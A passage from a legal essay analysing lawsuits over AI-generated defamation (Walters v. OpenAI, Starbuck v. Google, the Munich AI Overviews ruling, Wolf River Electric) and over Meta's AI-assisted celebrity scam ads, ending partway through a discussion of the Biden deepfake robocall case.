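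Cason also included Riehl's own knowledge in the objective test by considering a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position", someone who knew from experience that ChatGPT produces fiction. Few people who ask a chatbot about a stranger are in that position. A radio station thinking of hiring Walters would have seen the same line below the text box, but it would not have had the real complaint to compare with the output or a friend at SAF to call. If the objective test includes this much of what the actual reader knew, the strength of a depicted person's claim depends on who typed the question.

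The second ground was fault. Walters could not show even negligence, which in defamation means taking less care than a reasonable publisher would. He offered no evidence of what that care would be for an AI company, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make things up. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, under which a company is liable for every mistake, however careful it has been. She also found that Walters was a public figure on the subject of gun rights. He therefore had to show actual malice, which he could not do because it is harder to prove than negligence.

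The third ground was damages. Walters testified that the output had done him no harm. He argued that the law should presume harm anyway, as it often does when someone falsely accuses a person of a crime, but Cason held that his testimony rebutted the presumption. OpenAI also produced text messages in which he celebrated the "massive publicity" that the lawsuit brought him. Georgia requires a plaintiff to ask for a correction before seeking punitive damages, and Walters had not contacted OpenAI before suing.

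Riehl's disbelief decided the subjective test and largely explains the lack of damage, since a reader who believed the story might have repeated it or dropped Walters as a contact. It did not affect the ruling on fault. Even if Riehl had believed the story, Walters would have lost because he had no evidence that OpenAI was careless.

Goldman thinks the case was too weak to offer much guidance, but he draws two lessons for later plaintiffs. If a general disclaimer is enough to defeat a claim, suits of this kind will fail, because every major chatbot has one. A standard of care based on industry practice favours OpenAI, which is large enough to set that practice, while smaller companies might struggle to meet the standard.

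### Starbuck's 22 statements and their unknown readers

Starbuck's dispute with Google began in the same year as Walters's with OpenAI, but Starbuck complained to the company more than once before suing. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's first chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist and would supply arguments for executing him when asked. He posted about it on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee began corresponding with him. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. That month Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini. Starbuck wrote to Google again on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and these letters reached its legal department.

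The 22 outputs Starbuck is suing over all came after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Nine concern sexual misconduct or assault, including the rape of a minor. Four place him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others give him a criminal record, a nonexistent ex-wife and a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. He says the AI also invented sources for its claims. Google does not contend that any of the 22 outputs is true.

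Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July. This was a limited victory for Starbuck, because a motion to dismiss tests whether the plaintiff could win if the facts in the complaint were true, and in Delaware success only has to be possible, not probable. Adams did not find that Google defamed anyone. She also took no position on whether AI output "can be defamatory", because Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that it can.

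Much of the argument was about publication, which requires Starbuck to show that someone other than himself received the statements. His most striking evidence is an admission, allegedly generated by Google's AI, that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust the AI's output on this point while claiming that its output about him was false. Adams accepted the figure for now because it is at least possible that the system tracks its users and gave the right total. That seems unlikely, since chatbots do not normally have access to their operators' usage records, and a precise seven-digit total is the sort of detail they make up.

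Even an accurate total would count everyone who received some falsehood about Starbuck, not necessarily any of the 22 statements. Adams inferred that at least some of these people had also received those statements. If the evidence shows that only Starbuck saw the 22 statements, he will be in much the same position as the people in the TransUnion case whose mislabelled files never left the company.

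Starbuck also alleges that his children and colleagues received the statements, and he describes two other readers. One woman asked him whether assault allegations she had seen in a Google AI tool were true. Another person told him they believed he had taken part in the Capitol riot. He did not name either of them, and his lawyer admitted to the judge that finding them would probably be a problem later.

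Google cited Walters and argued that Starbuck had not shown that readers believed the outputs. Adams answered that Delaware law requires a plaintiff to prove only that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory. The precedent she relied on is about understanding a statement's damaging meaning, which is slightly different from believing it. Riehl understood that ChatGPT's output accused his friend of a crime. Under the Delaware rule, his disbelief might have reduced the damages, but it would not by itself have defeated the claim.

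Such a rule makes sense because depicted people rarely know who has read about them, let alone what each reader concluded, and a reader can do damage without being convinced. Someone who thinks a rape allegation is probably false may still decide not to hire the man. The argument for Georgia's approach is that a reputation consists only of what other people think, so if no one's opinion has changed, there is nothing to repair. Delaware still applies an objective test, and Google may yet win on it. Adams declined to follow Walters on that point only because Cason had ruled after the two sides exchanged evidence, which had not yet happened in the Delaware case.

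### Actual malice when no person wrote the statement

The parties agreed, for purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. That standard concerns what the speaker knew, which makes it hard to apply when no person composed the statement. OpenAI argued in Walters that nobody at the company knew about the output before Riehl saw it. The same is true of nearly everything a chatbot generates, so if that were always a complete defense, public figures could almost never win a case like this.

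A plaintiff suing a company must show that the people responsible for the publication had the guilty state of mind. Notifying the company of a false statement can help show this, because those people may then know about it before the chatbot repeats it. Neither side had given Adams the letters Starbuck sent to Google, but she thought it possible that they listed the same accusations he is now suing over, that they reached the staff who police Gemini's output, and that those staff did nothing. Google objected that Starbuck had sent the letters to its lawyers and not to its engineers, but she was not convinced at this stage that the legal department had no responsibility for what the AI published. Walters had no comparable evidence, because OpenAI first heard of the error when he sued.

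Adams also allowed Starbuck to rely on an alleged admission by Google's AI of a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whom Google's executives disagree with politically. Google says that manipulative prompts produced this. Before seeing any evidence, Adams would not rule out that the AI could examine its own design and had reported it accurately. This was generous even under Delaware's lenient standard, because a language model can easily make up a confession, and Starbuck's whole case is that this one makes things up. His letters will be much better evidence if they identify accusations that Gemini then repeated.

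### Warnings to users in Georgia, Delaware and Munich

OpenAI's warnings supported the finding that a reasonable reader would have doubted the output, and they also counted as part of the care the company had taken. In Delaware, Google asked Adams to consider its disclaimers too, although Starbuck's complaint did not mention them. She refused because she had no evidence of what they said, how prominent they were or whether people asking about Starbuck had seen them. She added that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood. A warning that a tool may make mistakes does not seem to answer an allegation that somebody designed it to produce false statements.

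Walters involved two kinds of warning. The line below the text box appeared under every answer, true or false, so it could not help a reader tell which answers to distrust. The other was a message that ChatGPT could not open the link to the document Riehl wanted to read, which gave anyone who saw it a specific reason to doubt the summary that followed. Cason relied on both, but her ruling is most persuasive for later cases in which the user received the second kind of warning, and most people who receive a false statement about someone do not.

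Google argued more broadly to a German court that users largely know AI-generated text to be unreliable and can follow the links to check it. LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, ruled against the company on 28 May 2026. A publishing house and its subsidiary had complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above ordinary search results. In January, searches combining a company name with the German word for "scam" had produced summaries linking the publishers to subscription traps and to bills for services supposedly agreed in phone calls that never took place. Google's own autocomplete suggested the search. Companies have reputations to protect just as people do, so the publishers were in the position of the depicted person.

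The AI had confused the publishers with other businesses. So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reports that the court accepted that users could research further but held that this did not excuse Google. Each overview was a complete statement that readers could understand on its own, and it gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges also remarked that Google was undermining its own feature by saying users shouldn't trust it.

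German courts had treated search engines as indirect infringers, with only limited responsibility for what other people's websites said. Google argued that it was therefore liable only once someone had alerted it to an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated the overviews as Google's own words, because they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) adds the practical reason that the publishers would have had no remedy if Google were not responsible, since the websites had never made the claims. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the theory of liability new.

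The Munich ruling conflicts with Walters less than it seems to. The publishers sought an order for Google to stop, which German law allows without proof of fault or financial loss, so two of the three grounds on which Walters lost could not have arisen there. The courts do differ on general warnings. Cason treated the reader's duty to check the output as part of what made it harmless, whereas the Munich judges left responsibility with the company that wrote the text. The Munich view looks better suited to search summaries, which people read quickly and often without meaning to consult an AI.

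The order is interim. In June 2026 Google said it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, describing the errors as "specific and narrow". An appeal would go to Munich's Higher Regional Court, and German proceedings over interim orders go no higher than that level. Germany's highest civil court could consider the question only if the dispute continued as a full lawsuit.

### Wolf River's lost customers

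Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, says that people believed a false statement about it and acted on it, which did not happen in Walters's case. In September 2024 its employees found that Google's AI-generated summaries said the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit. The company's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC vs. Google LLC* (2025), filed in March 2025, reproduces several versions of the claim with different dates and details. One cited an announcement by the attorney general that names ten parties in the solar business, none of them Wolf River. Google's autocomplete also suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name.

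Google's warning read "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional". According to Wolf River Electric, it appeared only after a reader clicked "Show more". Wolf River lists four pieces of business it lost within about a week in March 2025.

| Date | Lost work | Value | Reason the customer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Contract for a 12.8-kilowatt solar system | $39,680 | Lawsuits that appeared when he "Googled" the company |
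| 4 March | Proposal for a solar system | $26,400 | Online research showing a suit by the attorney general |
| 5 March | Contract for a 44.2-kilowatt solar system | $150,000 | Google's statements about the supposed suit |
| 11 March | A non-profit's solar and lighting projects | $174,044 | "Several lawsuits in the last year" involving the attorney general's office |

The most telling example is the $150,000 customer, who cancelled even after Wolf River's chief executive personally assured them that Google's statements were false. Riehl, by contrast, called a friend he trusted and accepted the answer. But he already doubted the claim he was asking about, whereas Wolf River's customer was hearing a denial from the company that stood to lose the sale.

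This is Wolf River's account, and Google could dispute what caused each cancellation. Only two of the four customers clearly named Google as their source. The listed losses come to about $390,000, far less than the $110 million to $210 million Wolf River has reportedly sought. The complaint asks for more than $50,000 on each of three defamation counts, because Minnesota's rules do not let a plaintiff name a higher figure at that stage. To recover anything close to the reported amount, Wolf River would have to prove extensive losses from people who read the summaries and never called, or win punitive damages. Wolf River sued in state court, and by June 2025 the case was in federal court in Minnesota.

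The customers were also misled and may have lost money. Suppose the $150,000 customer bought a similar system elsewhere for $165,000. The customer could not recover the extra $15,000 under defamation law, because the statement was about Wolf River. A fraud claim would require that someone at Google knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

Negligent misrepresentation comes closer, but American courts usually limit it to people who supply information in the course of business to guide a particular person or small group. They have been wary of extending it to everyone who reads something. Google would also point to its warning. Consumer-protection law mostly concerns what sellers claim about their own goods, and Google was not selling solar panels. The customers who cancelled therefore probably have no claim worth bringing. Customers have a stronger case when the wrong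 information comes from the company they are buying from, as with Air Canada's chatbot.

That leaves the Minnesota attorney general, who could act on their behalf and is best placed to protect them. But some of the summaries told readers to complain to that office about Wolf River, which was the wrong company, and Wolf River says that several customers did.

Wolf River has also sued under Minnesota's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, arguing that Google disparaged its business and was likely to confuse the public about its connection with the companies the state actually sued. The customers' confusion is central to that claim, but any remedy would go to Wolf River rather than to them. Beth Holland would likewise get nothing from a false-endorsement suit by her surgeon.

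### Damages, corrections and orders to stop

Damages best suit a plaintiff like Wolf River, which can point to cancelled contracts. Starbuck's injury is harder to value in money. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where he lives, does not presume damage and that he had not alleged any. Adams held that emotional distress is enough under Tennessee law. Starbuck says he fears that someone will attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit, and he mentions several death threats that the FBI is investigating. He can fear this without identifying anyone who believed a particular output. Although the distress is his, it still depends on the audience, because nobody would seek revenge for an accusation that everyone knew to be false.

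Compensation does not correct the record, and a correction is hard to deliver when each reader may have received a different text. A newspaper can print a correction where its readers will probably see it. ChatGPT's statement about Walters had one reader, who already knew it was wrong. The next day, Riehl and Walters both entered the same prompts word for word, and ChatGPT did not repeat the error. OpenAI had no article to take down, because a language model generates each reply by predicting one word after another rather than retrieving stored sentences. The same question can therefore produce a false accusation one time and a harmless answer the next.

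An expert witness for OpenAI in the Walters case considered it nearly impossible to foresee every such error, and said that checking each output for accuracy as the model produced it was not technically feasible. The witness was describing a chatbot that worked without internet access. The Munich court pointed out that a company whose AI summarises web pages can compare the summary with the pages. If Wolf River's description of the sources is right, none of them reported a lawsuit against it, so that check would have caught the error.

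The Munich publishers' experience suggests that correction is possible but slow. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, and Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address. They resubmitted the complaint through an online form. On 10 February a search still returned a text similar in its main points, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed and included a note not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google then argued that there was nothing left to prohibit. LG München I issued the order anyway, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, though it refused to ban two of the statements on the publishers' list.

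Such an order must also specify what it forbids. The Munich order lists particular claims, such as luring customers into subscriptions, and ties them to the overviews the publishers had copied. This suits an error that recurs in similar words, but the accusations against Starbuck kept changing. An order in early October 2025 that banned all the earlier ones would not have covered the shooting accusation, which first appeared on 17 October.

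Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but Adams did not require that at this stage. The most reliable fix would be to stop the AI from answering any question about him. That would protect him from more invented crimes, but it would also deny users accurate information about a public figure.

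## Celebrity scam advertisements: Forrest v. Meta and Bouck v. Meta

Wolf River's customers probably had no claim against Google for losses caused by its false summaries. People who lose money to a scam advertisement have a better claim, at least in theory, and so do the people whose faces the scammers use. Both groups have sued Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, over advertisements in which a well-known figure from business or finance seems to recommend an investment. Because the scammers are often abroad and hard to identify, both groups have argued that Meta not only carried the advertisements but also helped to make them with its own tools, some of which use generative AI.

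### The mining magnate in the advertisements

Andrew Forrest founded the Australian mining company Fortescue. In 2019 he began hearing from people who had lost money after seeing Facebook advertisements in which he appeared to endorse cryptocurrency and other investments. Some used deepfake videos of him, and others quoted investors who had supposedly turned $250 into millions within months. He complained to a senior Meta executive in Australia, who offered him a "direct line" for reporting the advertisements. He later wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg. He said the advertisements kept coming, and he sued Meta in California in September 2021.

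These facts come from the *Order Granting in Part Motion to Dismiss*, which Judge Casey Pitts of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued in June 2024. The order took Forrest's allegations as true. His main claim is misappropriation of his name and likeness, a Californian form of the right of publicity. He must show that Meta used his identity to its own advantage, without his consent, and that this injured him. Meta's fee for the advertising space was not enough to show advantage, since Meta might have earned as much from an advertisement without his face. Forrest answered that Meta profits from engagement and that a famous face holds people's attention. Pitts accepted this argument at the motion-to-dismiss stage. Under this theory, Meta can benefit from people looking at the advertisement even if they don't believe it.

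Users, not Forrest, suffered the large losses described in the order. Several Australian users lost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Forrest claimed that Meta had negligently failed to warn them and that this harmed him too. Pitts dismissed that claim because a warning would have protected the users. "At most, Dr. Forrest is a secondary victim," he wrote. He gave Forrest permission to amend the claim, and allowed the misappropriation claim and a general negligence claim to go ahead.

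In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, an online service loses the protection of Section 230 if it materially contributes to what makes the content illegal. Forrest alleged that one Meta tool mixed and matched an advertiser's images, video, text and audio to suit each viewer, and that a generative AI tool could add music and 3-D animation. Pitts held that there was a genuine factual dispute over whether such tools were neutral, so Meta could not win on Section 230 before the court had reviewed the evidence.

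Much of that evidence no longer exists. In August 2026 Pitts found that Meta could have kept data on the final form of the scam advertisements and chose not to, although its duty to preserve evidence began in 2019. According to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over 'gross negligence' in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026), he will instruct the jury to assume, for every missing record, that Meta's tools helped create the advertisement. He also barred Meta from arguing that Forrest needed its data to prove wrongdoing, and ordered it to pay his fees and costs. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Pitts did not find that Meta meant to cause harm.

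The instruction will help Forrest, but it may not be enough. If a scammer uploaded a finished deepfake and Meta's software only added music, the software played a part in the advertisement but did not obviously contribute to what made it illegal. At the time of the sanctions, observers expected Meta to seek dismissal on immunity grounds at a hearing before the end of 2026.

### The investors who bought the shares

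The plaintiffs in Bouck v. Meta are investors who say they lost more than $300 million on China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock. The *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the scheme worked. In advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*, or Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, appeared to promote a trading group. People who responded joined WhatsApp chats in which fake advisers urged them to buy the stock.

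Their buying helped push the price from $5.32 on 21 January 2025 to $7.90 on 29 January. The scammers' associates had secretly acquired 240 million shares and were selling them to the people in the chats. When the market learned of this on 30 January, the price fell to 15 cents, a 98% loss for anyone who had bought at $7.90 and held on.

The investors sued Meta for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud, among other claims. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let those three claims proceed. *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of his reasoning. The most important of the three tools at issue was Advantage+ Creative, which uses generative AI to write new text and alter images. The investors alleged that the scammers used Meta's tools to deploy at least 86 variations of the Subramanian advertisements.

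A Reuters journalist had tested the tool by asking for an advertisement about making "10% weekly returns". The tool produced versions with that phrase and others with lines the journalist had not written, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Seeborg reasoned that Meta still created such language even if a scammer's request inspired it. If the tool had written some of the false statements that drew the investors in, Section 230 would not protect Meta from liability for them.

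Aiding and abetting also requires knowledge of the fraud. Seeborg thought a jury could infer that Meta knew because the advertisements were "facially ridiculous". The one with Subramanian promised returns of 30 to 40 percent a day, for free, from a company that was not her employer. Meta replied that software does much of its screening, but Seeborg held that Meta could not use a program for the first check and then plead ignorance. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, objects that this skips the hard question of when a machine "knows" something.

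In *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, Tushnet points out another difficulty. Fraud victims must have relied reasonably on the lie, and if the advertisement was so absurd that Meta must have seen through it, it is unclear why the investors did not. They can fairly answer that California courts take a plaintiff's own knowledge and experience into account, and that a novice may not know that 30 percent a day is impossible. The fake advisers in the chats also had time to win people's trust. Still, the more obvious the fraud, the easier it is to prove what Meta knew and the harder it is to show that the victims' reliance was reasonable.

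The investors lost in June 2026 for a different reason. A 1998 statute, the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, bars class actions under state law that allege deception "in connection with" buying or selling certain securities, mainly those listed on national exchanges. Congress passed it because investors had been using state law to avoid stricter federal rules. The investors pointed out that the advertisements never mentioned China Liberal. Seeborg replied that, by their own account, they would not have joined the chats or bought the shares without the celebrity endorsements. If the false endorsements mattered to the purchase, the Act barred the suit, and if they did not, Meta had not caused the loss.

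The argument that got the Bouck plaintiffs past Section 230 helped Meta the second time, because if Meta's AI wrote some of the lies, the suit was about Meta's own misstatements to people buying shares. Forrest can make the same allegation about Meta's tools without this risk, since he is not suing as a share buyer.

Seeborg left the investors free to sue under federal securities law, but Goldman doubts that they will. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that private investors cannot use the main federal anti-fraud provision against someone who only aided a fraud, so these investors would have to show that Meta itself deceived them, knowingly or recklessly. An individual could still sue alone under state law, though few people can afford a lawsuit against Meta over a modest loss.

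Another judge dismissed two similar cases on the same ground in July, and the investors have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) reports that three users who had sent money or cryptocurrency to scammers filed a new class action in September. These users may avoid the 1998 Act if no listed security was involved. The rulings seem to mean that victims of a fake crypto wallet could sue together while victims of a nearly worthless listed share could not, which would be odd.

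### The face and the promise

On the day of his March ruling in Bouck, Seeborg dismissed a suit by people depicted in the advertisements for a very similar scheme. John Suddeth, a Florida investment professional, and other advisers said that scammers had used their names and pictures to promote shares in a Chinese healthcare company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026) explains the different result. The advisers alleged that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements, but not that Meta helped create them, so Section 230 barred most of their claims.

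They later narrowed the case, conceding that the impersonation took place only in WhatsApp chats. The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026) reports that Meta called this concession "fatal". Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that in August, Seeborg found Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling".

Alleging that AI was involved might not be enough to save every depicted plaintiff's claim. An investor complains of a false promise, so a tool that writes "start earning steady weekly income" contributes directly to the wrong. A celebrity complains of the use of a face, which the scammer usually supplies, so a tool that rewrites the caption adds to the fraud but not much to the celebrity's injury. A tool that turns a still photograph into a video or produces dozens of new pictures of the same person adds more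 to that injury. Courts have not yet drawn this distinction clearly, but the test of material contribution to the illegality seems to require it.

### What Meta had to know in Huckabee

Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, sued Meta over three advertisements from 2024 in which he appeared to endorse CBD, a cannabis-derived product. One advertisement linked to a fake Fox News article in which he recommended CBD "as a God-fearing Christian". "Numerous fans" bought the product. His suit relied on an Arkansas publicity statute that generally exempts service providers unless they know of a violation or are "aware of facts or circumstances" that make it apparent.

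A trial court in Delaware dismissed the case, but the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, revived the statutory claim in June 2026. In *Huckabee v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Phipps (2026) found that three facts together made it plausible that the misuse was apparent to Meta. Huckabee had opposed marijuana and its derivatives all his life, which made the endorsement suspicious. News outlets had reported on fake CBD advertisements on Facebook featuring other media figures. The Fox News link was also fake. The first two facts supported the claim but were not enough without the fake link.

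In *Scammy Ad Lawsuits Keep Vexing the Courts*, Goldman asks how Facebook was supposed to know that the linked page was fake, and why one bad link should reveal the truth about all three advertisements. The opinion answers neither question, is not binding on later courts, and covers only what Huckabee alleged. The trial court must now consider whether he adequately alleged that Meta, rather than the advertiser, used his identity for commercial benefit.

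Implausibility helps Huckabee more than it helped the investors, because he can argue that nobody at Meta should have believed the endorsement and need not explain why his fans did. The location of his case also helps him. Goldman notes that the Third Circuit treats publicity claims as intellectual property, which Section 230 does not cover. The Ninth Circuit limits that exception to federal intellectual-property rights, so Forrest cannot use it for his state-law claim.

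| Case | Who sued | Alleged role of Meta | Section 230 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrest | Depicted person | Its tools helped make the advertisements | No bar on the allegations; the defence remains open | Continuing after the August 2026 sanctions |
| Bouck | Audience | Its AI wrote text and altered images | No bar on the allegations | Dismissed under the 1998 securities statute |
| Suddeth | Depicted people | It spread the advertisements | Barred most of the original claims | Judge inclined towards dismissal in August 2026 |
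| Huckabee | Depicted person | It ran advertisements despite warning signs | Trial court rejected the defence at this stage | Returned to the trial court |

### A hypothetical: ten investors and a $500,000 face

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people see a fake advertisement in which a celebrity recommends a worthless investment. Ten of them lose $20,000 each, and the other 990 pay nothing. The celebrity would normally charge $500,000 for an endorsement. The platform earned $5,000 for running the advertisement, and a state could seek a civil penalty of $1,000 per viewer.

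| Legal framing | What it measures | Amount | Who receives it | Who goes unpaid if this is the only suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Money the investors lost by relying on the lie | $200,000 | The ten investors | The celebrity |
| Right of publicity | Market value of using the celebrity's identity | $500,000 | The celebrity | The ten investors |
| False endorsement | The same market value, if viewers were likely to be confused | $500,000, but not in addition to the publicity award | The celebrity | The ten investors |
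| Unjust enrichment of the platform | What the platform gained from the advertisement | $5,000 | Whoever brings the claim successfully | Nearly everyone, for most of their loss |
| Civil penalty | The number of people the seller tried to mislead | $1,000,000 | The state | The celebrity, and the investors unless the state also obtains refunds |

A $500,000 award would measure the fee for the celebrity's endorsement, not the investors' $200,000 loss. The fee would still be $500,000 if nobody had invested and the fraud damages were zero, or if 100 people had lost $20,000 each and the fraud damages were $2 million. If the scammers had used a local financial adviser whose endorsement has no market price, the fee might be close to nothing while the investors' losses stayed at $200,000.

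The licence fee is also partly fictional, because Forrest would presumably not have endorsed a crypto scam at any price. It puts a value on what the scammer took without permission, but excludes the damage to his reputation and the time he has spent trying to stop the advertisements.

A solvent defendant could pay both sides in full, for a total of $700,000, but a scammer is unlikely to have that much. If only the investors' $200,000 can be found and a court divides it in proportion to the two claims, the celebrity receives about $142,900 and each investor about $5,700. The celebrity would then receive most of the money the investors had handed over. An order to pay the scammer's profits to the celebrity would also give the celebrity money taken from the investors.

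The 990 viewers who didn't pay receive nothing under any of the framings, though some may have believed the advertisement. A public regulator is the party most likely to consider them. Rhode Island has sued Meta, alleging that it profits from scam advertisements and helps create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

### False endorsement and passing off

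False endorsement under the Lanham Act combines the two complaints, because the celebrity sues but must show that the audience was likely to be confused. Lawyers often show this with a consumer survey, and in the hypothetical they could also call the ten investors as witnesses.

The advisers in Suddeth alleged that the advertisements caused "consumer confusion" and diverted prospective clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Accused in Lawsuit of Profiting From Scam Impersonation Ads* (2025). They also argued that a Lanham Act claim falls within Section 230's exception for intellectual property. Seeborg disagreed because their false-endorsement claim did not involve an established federal right such as a trademark. A platform would be more exposed if its AI created the advertisement. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers writing about Bouck, warn that treating a platform as the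 creator could open it to direct claims under the Lanham Act.

American celebrities can usually claim both false endorsement and a violation of their right of publicity in the same lawsuit, but they cannot collect twice for the same loss. The singer Tom Waits sued the snack company Frito-Lay over a radio commercial that used an imitator of his voice. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit upheld his damages for misappropriation of his voice but struck out a further $100,000 for false endorsement because it duplicated those damages.

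England has no general right of publicity, so a celebrity's claim there depends much more on whether the audience was misled. The usual claim is passing off, which protects the goodwill of a business against misrepresentation. In Irvine v Talksport, a radio station had sent potential advertisers a brochure with a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine. The station had altered the photograph, in which he was holding a mobile phone, so that he seemed to be listening to a radio marked "Talk Radio". In 2002 Mr Justice Laddie held that a false endorsement could be passing off. Irvine had to show that he had a significant reputation or goodwill, and that a "not insignificant" section of his market would think the picture meant he endorsed the station.

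Laddie awarded £2,000. The Court of Appeal raised this to £25,000 in 2003, because Irvine would not have agreed to an endorsement for less. The claim depended on what the recipients would think, but Irvine did not have to show that any of them had spent money because of the picture.

Fenty v Arcadia shows how much the audience's likely belief matters. Arcadia's fashion chain Topshop sold a T-shirt with a photograph of the singer Rihanna, whose surname is Fenty. It had a licence from the photographer but not from her. Topshop had publicised its connections with Rihanna, and the photograph resembled the publicity for one of her albums, so her fans were likely to think she had authorised the shirt. The Court of Appeal ruled for her in 2015 on those facts, but it did not hold that selling a shirt with a celebrity's picture is always passing off. One of the judges thought the case was close to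 the borderline.

The celebrity in the hypothetical advertisement would probably recover a similar fee through passing off if enough viewers believed the endorsement was real. A prominent label reading "AI-generated, not endorsed" could defeat that claim, and the celebrity would have no publicity right to rely on instead.

### Fraud, identity theft and restitution

Criminal law also distinguishes between the advertisement's two victims, the person depicted and the audience misled. Federal wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money or property through lies sent electronically, and its obvious victims are the people who pay.

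Identity theft, unlike fraud, requires that the identity used belong to a real person. Federal law prohibits using someone else's "means of identification" without lawful authority and with the intent to commit another crime. A name can qualify, and the definition also includes voice prints and other unique physical representations. But the offence depends on the other crime, which in a scam advertisement is usually the fraud on the audience, so using a celebrity's face in an obvious parody would not be enough. An aggravated version of the offence adds two years in prison, and the Supreme Court held in 2023 that it applies only when the misuse of identity is at the "crux" of the crime. A fake endorsement is a plausible example, because the lie is about who is recommending the investment.

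The choice of charge affects restitution, the money a court orders a convicted offender to pay to victims. For fraud, federal courts must generally order repayment of the victims' losses, which would be $200,000 in the hypothetical. For identity theft, a court can order payment for the time the victim reasonably spent repairing the damage. If the celebrity spent 40 hours getting the advertisement removed and the court valued that time at $300 an hour, the award would be $12,000. The $500,000 licence fee would probably not count, because restitution covers actual losses and the celebrity did not lose an existing deal.

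Forrest also brought a private criminal prosecution against Facebook in Australia, under money laundering laws rather than laws protecting his image. Federal prosecutors discontinued it in 2024. Convicting the scammers would not make Meta pay restitution unless a court also convicted Meta.

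## The fake Biden robocall and California's election deepfake laws

A voter who believes a fake message from a candidate usually loses no money, so fraud law is little help, and the candidate can rarely show which votes were lost because of it. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Three of them later won $7,500 each from the man behind the calls, although none of the three had believed the message. In September 2024, California passed two laws against deceptive election deepfakes, one of which let anyone who received such a fake sue. A federal judge ruled against both laws within a year.

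### The robocall

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, asked an associate in November 2023 whether he could make an AI recording of Biden's voice. Kramer gave him a script on 19 January 2024, four days before the primary. The associate, a New Orleans magician, charged $150, according to Ramer (2025) in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. The recording used a Biden catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", told listeners to save their vote for the November election, and ended with "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday."

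In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) of 26 March, Judge Steven McAuliffe described how the calls went out. Kramer hired the company Voice Broadcasting to play the message to about 25,000 phone numbers on the evening of Sunday 21 January. He had the calls display the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former leader of the state Democratic Party. Sullivan was running a campaign to persuade Democrats to write Biden's name on their ballots, because he had not entered the primary. Biden won it as a write-in candidate. Voice Broadcasting suggested adding a line, in a different voice, with a number to ring to avoid further calls, and the number given was Sullivan's personal one. By 7:12 that evening, 9,581 calls had gone out.

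The calls misused Biden's voice and Sullivan's phone number, but neither of them sued. Most of the claims a depicted person usually brings would have been weak in Biden's case. Right-of-publicity and false-endorsement claims generally require that the voice be used to sell something, which Kramer was not doing, and it would have been hard to show that advice to skip a primary had damaged a president's reputation.

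Nancy Marashio, James Fieseher and Patricia Gingrich, New Hampshire voters who had received the call on their home landlines, sued. The national League of Women Voters and its New Hampshire branch, which encourage and help people to vote, joined the suit. The defendants were Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, its affiliate Life Corporation, and Lingo Telecom, a phone company that had carried the calls.

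### Why voters who recognised the fake could recover

All three voters realised that the message was false and not from Biden, and all three voted in the primary. Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation argued that these voters had therefore suffered no injury. McAuliffe disagreed, writing that a "clumsy and unsuccessful" attempt to suppress their votes was still an attempt.

The voters relied on four statutes. In the same court's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc worked out what Kramer owed each voter.

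| Statute | What was wrong with the call | Sum for each voter |
|---|---|---|
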